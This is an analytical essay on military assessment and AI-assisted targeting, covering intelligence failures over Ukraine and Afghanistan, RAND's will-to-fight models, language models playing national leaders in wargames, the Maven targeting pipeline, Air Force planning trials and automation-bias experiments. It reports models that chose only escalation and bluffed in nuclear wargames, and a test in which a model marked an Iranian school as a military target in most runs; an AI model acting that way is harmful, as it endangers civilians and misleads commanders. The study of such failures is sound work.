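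Reports from the field may have made the Afghan estimate less accurate. War Room, the US Army War College's podcast, discusses optimism in reporting and the need to hold commanders accountable for their assessments. American officers were helping to build the forces they had to assess, which gave them a reason to see progress.

In Ukraine, the error went the other way. Congress heard that Kyiv would fall in three or four days and that the war would last two weeks. Sue Gordon, formerly the second most senior US intelligence official, thought analysts might have relied too much on counting Russia's military and cyber tools. Russia had not directly fought a major land war since the 1980s, but its busy arms export industry led some people to expect that it had many more missile systems and aircraft ready for use than it did. Baltic Sentinel's *What the West Got Wrong About the Russia-Ukraine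 War* describes a widespread belief that reforms after the 2008 war with Georgia had transformed the Russian army.

Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien give the fullest criticism in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a review for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They find that experts grossly overestimated Russia, dismissed Ukraine's chances and were remarkably certain about both. Their article on the review, *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong*, links the error to a style of analysis built on *The Military Balance*, an annual count of the world's troops and equipment. They write that the standard analysis paid almost no attention to documented corruption in the Russian army, its rote exercises or its failed attempts to become professional.

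Officials disagree about whether they lacked this information or had it and gave it too little weight. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then director of the DIA, told the senators that his analysts had seen Russia's reforms from outside but not the "hollow force" inside, which was short of sergeants and trained leaders. Robert Ashley, a former DIA director, told the Associated Press that "we knew all of those things existed", including low morale and heavy drinking. In Ashley's account, analysts failed to foresee how these weaknesses would compound once the army attempted even simple operations.

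The agencies also had evidence of Ukrainian resolve. They had reviewed private polling that suggested strong support for resistance. Civilians in Kharkiv, a mostly Russian-speaking city near the border, were learning to shoot, and eight years of war in the eastern Donbas region had hardened opinion against Moscow. More sensors can supply missing facts, but an analyst still has to decide how much weight to give a poll the agency already has.

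Berrier's explanation changed. In March 2022, he testified that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because they seemed less ready than they should have been, and called this "a bad assessment on my part". By May, he was saying that the intelligence community as a whole had never assessed that they lacked will, and that the pessimism was about their capacity to face so large an army. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, also separated will from capacity, and announced a review of how the agencies assess both.

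The distinction is reasonable, but it is a weaker excuse than it seems. An attacker loses time, fuel and officers to a small force that keeps fighting, so that force's capacity depends partly on its will. A staff that rates capacity from equipment and assesses will separately has already made an assumption about will. Berrier himself told King that will to fight had been "everything" in the struggle.

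The estimates also affected events. Cohen and O'Brien conclude that pessimism restricted military aid before the invasion, and King thought a better forecast would have brought help earlier. An ally that expects a quick defeat sends fewer weapons, and soldiers without weapons have less reason to stay. A forecast of defeat can therefore help cause it, which makes it hard to judge the forecast's accuracy afterwards.

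American intelligence did much better on intent. It correctly predicted that Russia would invade, and King praised its account of where the Russian troops were and what part Belarus would play. An invasion requires months of visible preparation, and agencies did worse on intentions that required less. They expected more Russian cyberattacks than came, and Haines could offer only several competing theories about why.

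### What the failures say about people

The analysts who expected a Ukrainian collapse had polls, visitors' reports and years of contact with Ukrainian forces through American training, which is much of the context that human analysts are supposed to contribute. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence against using machines, even if they went wrong by favouring what they could count and software would do the same faster. There was no machine forecast to compare with the estimates that officials defended in Congress, so neither failure shows whether people judge morale better or worse than software would.

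A model trained on recent wars would also have had trouble, because in February 2022 its latest example of an American-trained army under attack would have been the Afghan army. People apparently had Afghanistan in mind too. In a private briefing weeks before the invasion, someone asked US intelligence officials whether Zelenskyy was a Churchill or a Ghani.

CNN's *US Intelligence community launches review following Ukraine and Afghanistan intel failings* reports that a small intelligence agency within the State Department assessed Ukraine's ability to resist more accurately. That one success could be luck, and an army would want to see the agency's record over many wars before copying its methods. The failures over Ukraine and Afghanistan can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because they drew attention by being failures. CNAS (2022), another Washington think tank, carried a reply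 to an earlier version of O'Brien's criticism. The reply grants that he raises important questions, but says he makes key errors and misjudges the experts on Russia's military.

### RAND's model of will to fight

Three years before Kabul fell, RAND published a method for assessing will to fight. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) modelled what keeps military units fighting, and *National Will to Fight* (McNerney, Connable and colleagues) proposed 15 variables that shape a government's decision to continue a war. The DIA drew on this work for an analysts' guide in January 2023. The National Intelligence University thesis describes the guide's four categories.

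| Category | What analysts assess | Some of the factors |
|---|---|---|
| National will | Whether leaders will sustain the war | Popular support, government cohesion, allies, economic strength |
| Combat will | Whether forces will sustain operations | Leadership, cohesion, training, ideology, desperation, revenge |
| Operating environment | Conditions that develop during the fighting | Fatigue, food and water, time in combat, leaders killed |
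| Adversary's military | What the enemy is likely to do on the battlefield | Artillery fire, surprise, flank attacks, atrocities |

Most of these factors are qualitative. An analyst can count a battalion's tanks but has to judge its cohesion, and another analyst may judge it differently. The list helps analysts remember factors such as leadership and revenge, but it provides no way to weigh one factor against another, such as revenge against fatigue.

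The thesis applies four factors to Ukraine: popular support, government cohesion, allied engagement and military training. It finds that Ukraine's will was "weak at best" in 2014 and that all four factors had strengthened significantly before the 2022 invasion. The writer already knew both outcomes and describes having been anchored to a narrow first view of Ukraine. With dozens of factors to choose from and only two outcomes to explain, an analyst can nearly always find a set that fits in hindsight. Testing the method would require forecasts that analysts write down before the fighting starts.

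Connable and colleagues also found that military simulations and war games either leave out will to fight or include only minor stand-ins for it. Hodges, Connable and colleagues date efforts to represent human behaviour in military simulations to at least 1997, but the US Army's modelling office formally recognised the gap only in 2018. When the RAND team added will-to-fight factors to simulations, the results of combat always changed, sometimes significantly.

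A hypothetical example shows why. In a simple model of attrition that goes back to the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. If both sides have equally good weapons, *A*² − *D*² stays constant throughout the fight, where *A* and *D* are the numbers of attackers and defenders still fighting. If 120 attackers meet 100 defenders and everyone fights to the death, the attackers win with about 66 survivors, since 120² − 100² is 4,400 and its square root is roughly 66.

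Now suppose the attackers give up after losing 20 per cent of their force, while the defenders will accept losses of 40 per cent. When the attackers are down to 96, about 69 defenders remain. The defenders have lost 31 per cent, so they hold their position and win. The starting numbers and weapons are the same as before, so a simulation without these breaking points would have predicted the wrong winner.

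The calculation also shows the limit of RAND's result. Adding will changed the simulation's outcomes, which proves that the simulation is sensitive to will but not that the new outcomes are closer to real battles. Someone still has to supply the breaking points. If an analyst had entered the assumptions of January 2022 about Ukrainian soldiers, the simulation would have produced the same mistaken forecast with greater apparent precision.

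In *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, Connable (2022) calls will to fight the most important factor in war and presents RAND's unit and national models as aids to understanding and forecasting it. A critic in War on the Rocks objects that RAND's work on units concentrates on the battlefield and misses the political will behind a war. RAND's national model answers part of this objection, but the Afghan case supports the rest. A government's collapse can decide what soldiers do, so an analyst who assessed the units and the government separately could have rated the units fairly and still failed to foresee the outcome.

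*After US underestimated Ukraine, DIA developed 'will to fight' analysis* (Breaking Defense, 2024) reports that the DIA's director told an audience the agency had applied its method to several militaries, including China's, by November 2024. He gave no conclusions. The secrecy is understandable, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the method forecasts better than the judgements it replaced.

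### Language models in the place of leaders

A staff could instead ask a language model to play the enemy commander. Researchers have tried this mostly with models playing national leaders in a crisis. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models have since been superseded, so the findings need retesting before anyone applies them to current ones.

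*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with graduate students at US universities. The students played governments and other organisations in four crises involving the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus that instructors had written. The models received the same briefings and menus. In the first round, the models' choices matched the students' between 25 per cent (Grok 4.1) and 54 per cent (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent.

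That second figure is worse than it looks, because each menu had three to six options and a player choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Part of the fall may come from the study's design, though. The students made their second choices after hearing and discussing the results of the first round, whereas under the published prompt a model gives its choices for both rounds in one answer. The models therefore seem to have planned their second moves without knowing what the others had done. The study also had no second group of students to show how often people would agree with each other, and students are not experienced commanders.

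The models' explanations were more uniform than their choices. About a third mainly concerned stability and avoiding escalation. Few showed adversarial reasoning, in which a player considers how to exploit or outwit an opponent, although this is mostly how an enemy commander thinks. A staff that used the models to stand in for an enemy commander might prepare for an opponent who shares its wish to de-escalate.

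Payne's experiment produced nearly the opposite behaviour. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game randomly replaced some actions with more escalatory ones, and only the player affected knew that the change was an accident.

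The models bluffed and reasoned about each other's beliefs, which suggests that software can represent an adversary to some degree. But none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. Under pressure, they only reduced the level of violence. Human leaders sometimes back down, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Deadlines also reversed the results. Claude won all its open-ended games and a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games and won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

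Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the contrast. Menus, roles and deadlines appear to matter a great deal. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers changed a model's crisis decisions by rewording the prompt or just running it again. An officer who asks a model once about the enemy's intentions and receives a fluent account has seen only one of several possible answers, and needs to ask again in different words to learn how much they vary.

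Stand-ins also tend to be too alike. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) notes that simulated survey respondents lack the variety of real people. In war, the exceptions can matter most, because one company that runs may open a gap in a line that nine others are holding. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), which the US Army helped fund, also found that model agents resolved conflicts differently from people. Nobody in these experiments was cold, hungry or under shellfire, so the results offer little guidance on how frightened troops behave.

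Governments' past decisions are a better comparison for models than students' decisions because they had real consequences. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the choices of eight models in a crisis over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. However, a model's training data may have included accounts of those disputes, which the model could simply repeat. Crises that begin after a model's training ends would make a fairer test. For now, the models are more useful for suggesting enemy moves that a tired staff has overlooked than for predicting which move the enemy will make.

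### Reading morale from messages and surrenders

Supporters of automation can reply that armies no longer need to guess at morale, because soldiers now reveal it in huge quantities of text and speech. Software can transcribe intercepted calls, follow social media and count surrenders every day, at a volume no team of linguists could handle. Research on civilians shows that text does carry information about mood. *The Social Emotional Web (2022)* reviews studies in which the combined sentiment of tweets followed daily and weekly rhythms of mood and tracked differences in wellbeing between places. Researchers have since used language models to measure a wider range of emotions.

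The Ukrainian case gives this view some support. Private polling pointed towards resistance while senior analysts expected collapse, so a statistical summary of opinion might have served Washington better than expert impressions did. But soldiers, unlike most civilians who tweet, have an enemy to deceive and officers checking their phones. Soldiers who complain about food and commanders may still fight well the next morning. Surrender counts depend on whether troops can give up safely as well as whether they want to, and may rise only once a unit is already breaking.

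Even a good signal would produce many false alarms, because collapse is rare. Suppose that one battalion in twenty is about to break, and that software flags 80 per cent of those battalions but also 20 per cent of the sound ones. Of 1,000 battalions, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 190, so only about 17 per cent of its warnings would be right. That is more than three times the base rate of 5 per cent. A warning would be enough to justify sending a drone or questioning prisoners from the flagged battalion, but it would be a poor reason to order an assault on the assumption that the defenders will run.

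An enemy who knows about the software can also feed it false evidence. A few hundred staged calls about hunger and desertion cost less than a dummy tank. The DIA's director warned in 2024 that AI was already helping false information to spread and making it harder to separate fact from fiction. Analysts can guard against such deception by following changes within one unit over time and checking them against behaviour that is expensive to fake, such as abandoning equipment.

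An army could test the claim with fairly few resources. Before each of several dozen attacks, it would record the software's forecast of which enemy units will hold, and forecasts from analysts who have not seen the software's. Afterwards, it would compare both with what the units did. It should also record a crude forecast that every unit will hold, which uses no messages and would be right 95 per cent of the time on the invented figures above.

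## What tests and exercises show machines can do

Machines have done well in tests of tasks such as finding a vehicle in an image, matching a weapon to it and planning an aircraft's route. They work many times faster than a human staff, and in one US trial the best of them produced far more usable plans than trained personnel did. These tasks are much easier to test than forecasting enemy morale, because nobody can check such a forecast until the battle is over. The published results cover speed much more thoroughly than accuracy.

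The first argument for automation is that there is too much data for analysts to review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimates that the available analysts spent 97 per cent of their time fetching files and 3 per cent on analysis. If nobody watches the video of a farmhouse, nobody will learn from it that the family is still at home. Even moderately accurate software may therefore improve on a staff that never gets to most of its footage.

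### From sensor feeds to a fire order

At US Central Command, the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026, it had more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

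Public demonstrations and Palantir's documents show how the work passes between software and people.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Shows satellite images, drone video, radar and signals on one map | Choose the area and the sources |
| Detecting | Draws a yellow box around each object that resembles a known type of target | Confirm, correct or reject the label |
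| Nominating | Keeps the object with its supporting data and shows its priority | Decide whether it is a valid target |
| Matching | Ranks the aircraft or guns that could attack it | Choose one |
| Ordering | Sends the target data and fire order to the artillery's own computers | Approve the order |
| Assessing | Displays new imagery and stores damage reports | Judge what the attack achieved |

In the demonstrations, the software ranks the possible attackers by time to strike, distance and fuel. These quantities are measurable, and a computer can compare them across fifty aircraft better than an officer can. The ranking does not establish whether the truck under the trees belongs to the enemy. The software ranks weapons for a farmer's truck just as efficiently as for a launcher, so every later stage depends on what people decided in the second and third stages.

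Language models let users question the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which builds Maven's image-recognition models, credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the rate was about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. At the higher rate, a headquarters working around the clock would receive a target every 17 seconds. Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding. CSIS holds that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but offers no error rates to support this.

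### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for the system comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

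The exercises covered the whole process, from finding a target to firing at it. They started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tried each new version. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the first trial, in August 2020, was disappointing, but that by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting.

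The comparison counts only the people in each cell. It leaves out many others whose work the smaller cell relied on, including those who labelled the training images and the engineers of at least 21 companies. It also gives no number of wrong identifications for either cell, and practice targets have no residents nearby whom a mistake could harm. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged it by the efficiency of targeting. Crifasi's article for the Modern War Institute likewise calls time the most compelling measure of AI in targeting. That is reasonable for an artillery unit that must fire before the enemy does, but a cell could double both its speed and its mistakes and still score well on that measure.

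The saving would still be large if a full count of supporting staff raised the 20 to 200, because the corps would have done the work with a tenth of the people. Other exercises also suggest savings. The NGA's director said at a conference covered by Breaking Defense (2025) that in one exercise a targeting cell cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes.

An episode from the corps's trials also shows why exercises are useful. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it. Engineers could reduce this practical limit, but they needed soldiers who knew what the right answers looked like and whose workload left them time to notice the problem.

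Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each to attack or dismiss a target. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing but make these decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough for a tank in an open field, but in the farm example the 72 seconds would have run out before the drone returned. Speed in exercises also doesn't show how civilians fare in operations. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm.

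### Machine plans against human plans

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that other parts of military planning could make savings like the corps's. Their most ambitious example is the daily schedule of air missions, which takes 72 hours to prepare. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day begins because a late addition takes an aircraft away from another mission and upsets the plans for refuelling, escorts and radio frequencies. Parcel companies such as FedEx already use software to solve this kind of scheduling problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think planners could use similar software to assign aircraft to targets in a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18.

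Part of the argument for a shared target database is safety. Air planners have mostly kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, so two headquarters can hold different versions. If one moves a building to the no-strike list while the other works from last night's file, a pilot may still attack it. A shared database would prevent this error, which officers at the second headquarters could not catch through good judgement because they have no reason to doubt their file.

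These benefits are forecasts, because the proposed tools do not exist yet. The main obstacle is data, much of which is stored in the local files of small units. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also doubt that software can reliably choose weapons and plan the tactics of a mission, and would leave those tasks to experienced people.

The US Air Force had tested something close to that task in the summer of 2025. In the second of its DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), six companies and one Air Force team built software to match weapons to targets, and crews using it competed against crews without it. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the crews without it took 16 minutes to produce three. These figures come from a Space Force general who helped run the trials, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite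 Hallucinations*. He also said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

The official account, published by the Air Force's Air University, is more favourable. It describes the software as comparable to people in accuracy after only two weeks of development. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Both accounts can be true, because an algorithm that ignores cloud will repeat the mistake in every plan where cloud matters, but one correction will fix them all. Human errors are more scattered, so they are harder to correct but less likely to spoil every option at once.

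Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A reviewer trying to read them all in the same hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, software would have to choose which few to show, and the criteria for that choice would matter more than the number of solutions generated.

The third trial, in September 2025, gave the most striking result in machines' favour. Personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan responses to problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. People took about 19 minutes per plan, and evaluators rated 48 per cent of the plans viable and tactically valid. The best software took less than a minute and scored 97 per cent, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Nobody observed any invented facts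 in the machines' output. One lieutenant, initially sceptical, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of background, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could use them, and the one-minute figure does not include that work. The organisers also had to add the effects of weather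 by hand.

The comparison also exaggerates the difference between the tools and the human planners, because the 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, while the 48 per cent figure is for the planners as a group. An army could fairly answer that it would buy only the best tool, but it would then need to test that tool on a new scenario, because part of a winner's margin is usually luck.

Luck and formatting are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 49 percentage points, though. The trial supports a fairly strong conclusion that software can beat stressed people when the relevant facts are already written down and a plan must quickly satisfy many known constraints. Producing such options is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a staff reaches an executable plan. None of the tools was ready for operational use, but DefenseScoop reports that by May 2026 the Air Force and Space Force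 were testing several in combination. The planners in Las Vegas also took the facts in the briefing as given, whereas an analyst at the farm has to find out whether the file is true.

### How often the software recognises what it sees

Errors enter the file at the recognition stage, and public figures on recognition accuracy are patchy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that in Maven's first combat trials, in the Middle East, an algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy after a week. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts of the XVIII Airborne Corps, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions.

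Much of the variation in success rates comes from the background of the images. In *Project Maven* (2026), Manson reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan managed only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, adds that the software struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, which one person could label in about a month at a minute per image. Obtaining 10,000 suitable pictures of a new enemy's vehicles in a new season is harder than labelling them.

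These percentages are not a reliable measure of what software can do in December 2026. The NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. That is plausible after years of retraining, but the agency gives no percentage and does not describe the test. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, its director gave a figure only for speed, an 80 per cent improvement in the delay before detections appear. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether performance still drops as much in unfamiliar terrain.

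A commander needs to know at least two rates: the share of real targets the software finds and the share of harmless objects it wrongly flags. A single accuracy figure of 60 per cent could describe software that misses many tanks or software that labels many tractors as tanks, which is much more dangerous to farmers.

Newer tests of language models cover more than recognition. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of tasks such as locating people from fragmentary information. In some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only a few highly trained experts could do before. Anthropic ran the tests because it was worried about misuse. The results also weaken any claim that piecing together scattered clues will always require a human, though locating a person is only part of target development.

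In a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 treated a primary school in Iran as a military target in between 69 and 72 per cent of simulated trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The test followed a real US strike on a school in Minab in February, which Livingstone (2026) describes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Because the test repeated one scenario, it measured how consistently the model made a particular mistake, not its error rate for schools in general. The simulation also resembled a video game more than a headquarters. But when an error recurs in about seven runs out of ten, asking the model again will often fail to expose it.

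An army could learn more by routinely counting such choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) proposes doing this for language models that act as commanders in simulated conflicts. Its proposed measures include a civilian target rate and a dual-use target rate, which covers objects that serve both civilians and soldiers. Adding similar counts to the next Scarlet Dragon exercise would show whether the errors change as the cell speeds up. The results for language models might soon be out of date, since the model inside Maven can change. In 2026, after a contract dispute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and any replacement would need its own tests.

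### Rationing human checks by confidence

If software can't be right every time and people can't check everything, an army has to choose what to check. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a controller that automatically makes this choice for each target. They worked at the US Army War College with support from the XVIII Airborne Corps, and they worry that satellites could produce thousands of detections within seconds. In a hypothetical case where 3,000 detections each needed two minutes of checking, ten analysts would take ten hours, and many of the detected vehicles would have moved by then.

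The controller has two inputs, the classifier's confidence score and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. Both run from 0 to 100. The designer uses fuzzy logic, dividing each scale into overlapping low, moderate and high ranges so that a value near a boundary belongs partly to both. Nine if-then rules set the level of human involvement for each combination, from the maximum when confidence and tolerance are both low to the minimum when both are high.

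In the paper's example, the tolerance is 33, which counts as half low and half moderate, and the confidence is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high. Four of the nine rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Minimum involvement has the value 0, moderate 0.5 and maximum 1. If two of the four rules give moderate involvement, one gives minimum and one gives maximum, the weighted average is 0.5. This lies between the cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75, so the controller selects moderate involvement.

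At the maximum setting, a person verifies the software's output at every stage. At the minimum setting, the software detects the target, selects a weapon and checks for danger to friendly troops and civilians, and a person only validates and authorises the strike at the end. The moderate setting works like the minimum one, except that a person must inspect the result if the confidence score or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold. An officer gives the final authorisation at every setting.

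This is a sensible way to allocate scarce attention if the score is, as Lowrance and colleagues treat it, the probability that the target is there. Most classifiers produce the score with a function called softmax, which converts the network's raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, as probabilities do. But the conversion does not ensure that detections scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call such confidence estimates "often dubious" because classifiers can give wrong answers high scores.

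Suppose that in summer 90 per cent of the detections a classifier scores at 0.9 are correct. In winter, with snow on the ground, it still gives many objects 0.9, but only 60 per cent of those detections are correct, so errors rise from 100 to 400 per 1,000. Because the controller sets the amount of human checking from the score, this poor calibration means that checking does not increase when it is most needed.

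Raising the probability a commander requires also offers less protection when the machine's scores are too high. A cautious commander demands a higher probability *p* that the target is a real launcher, as in the earlier calculation, but the controller sees only the score. If only 60% of targets scored at 0.9 are real launchers, a commander who requires 0.85 would approve targets that fall far short of that requirement.

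One safeguard would be to send a random one in twenty of the high-scoring detections to an analyst, whatever the controller decides. From 1,000 detections, the analyst would check 50. About five of those would be wrong in summer and about 20 in winter, a difference large enough to notice within a day. The checks would take little time, but they work only if the analyst can find out whether a detection was correct, perhaps from a closer image or a patrol.

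Lowrance and colleagues left experiments with the controller for later work. They suggest that a future version could learn how much human involvement to require, through rewards and penalties based on whether people had to correct its earlier decisions. This could go wrong if busy officers approve everything, because the lack of corrections would train the controller to require fewer checks.

Even a well-calibrated score would not have revealed that the truck under the trees belonged to a farmer.

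### What a reviewer can add

Every route through the controller ends with an officer, so it matters how many mistakes one reviewer can remove. That depends heavily on how rare real targets are, as it did for warnings that a battalion was about to break. Suppose a district has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles and 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilian ones. It flags 90 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so only about 15 per cent of its 585 flags are right.

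The detector is still useful because it cuts the number of vehicles analysts need to look at from 10,000 to 585, or about one in seventeen, though it misses ten real targets. If a reviewer then removes 90 per cent of the false flags and mistakenly discards 10 per cent of the true ones, 81 military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones remain. The share of correct flags rises to 62 per cent, which is a great improvement but still well short of the reasonable certainty that positive identification requires.

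A second reviewer of the same quality would raise the share to about 94 per cent, but only if they worked from independent evidence. Suppose the false flags come from an old database that still lists certain car parks as army depots, years after farmers' cooperatives took them over, and the software gives extra weight to any truck parked there. A reviewer who looks the site up in the same database will find it listed as a depot and have no reason to remove the flag.

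| Who checks the flags | Military vehicles left | Civilian vehicles left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| One reviewer with independent evidence | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Two reviewers with independent evidence | 73 | 5 | 94% |
| One reviewer, when half the false flags come from the shared database | 81 | 272 | 23% |
| One reviewer, when all the false flags come from the shared database | 81 | 495 | 14% |

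In the last case, the review is slightly worse than no review, because the reviewer still discards nine real targets and catches no errors. Even when only half the false flags come from the shared database, most of the benefit disappears. More reviewers would not help if they all consulted the same entry. Their signatures would make the file look better checked without adding any evidence.

The calculation also shows that automation is safest where a large share of the vehicles are military. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, as they might be along a front line that civilians have fled, the same detector would correctly flag 4,500 and wrongly flag 250. About 95 per cent of its flags would then be right before anyone reviewed them. An army could use a detector that had worked well there, unchanged, in a farming district behind the front and find that most of its flags were wrong.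 In that district, the most valuable check on a flagged truck would be one that doesn't use the database, such as a patrol's report from that morning or a call to somebody who knows who parks there.

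## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The reviewers in those calculations judged each flag on its merits, whatever the software had suggested. Real reviewers may trust software too much or too little, and people have died after both mistakes. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved had an established practice of favouring the automatic settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment*, the combat system aboard the Vincennes correctly identified the airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer.

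Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is more reliable than one's own view. An experimenter who knows the right answer can measure both by recording what people think before and after they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure reliance in roughly this way. The informative cases are those where the person's initial answer differs from the machine's.

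| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person followed wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rejected wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person refused right advice |

Some researchers count every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. This inflates the measured rate of over-reliance, because the advice did not change those answers. Most experiments also miss a second form of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these mistakes errors of omission.

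### The aircraft task in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Sweden, a simple military task. Respondents saw a picture of an aircraft and had to decide from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They first did five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten timed rounds, the last five of which were harder.

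After each answer, a supposed team member offered an identification, and the respondent could keep or change the answer. The text described the team member as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the advice was right. Respondents received no advice in one round out of nine.

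Respondents changed their answers after 23 per cent of the recommendations. Because the advice was right only half the time, it agreed with the first answer in about half the rounds, and in those rounds respondents had no reason to switch. They may therefore have changed their answers in up to 46 per cent of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that respondents with a middling background in AI switched most often after advice from an algorithm. They combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it into one index, and estimated the switching rate at each level. The rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, rose to 25 per cent in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate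 their grasp of it. However, the upper end of the curve rests on few people, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

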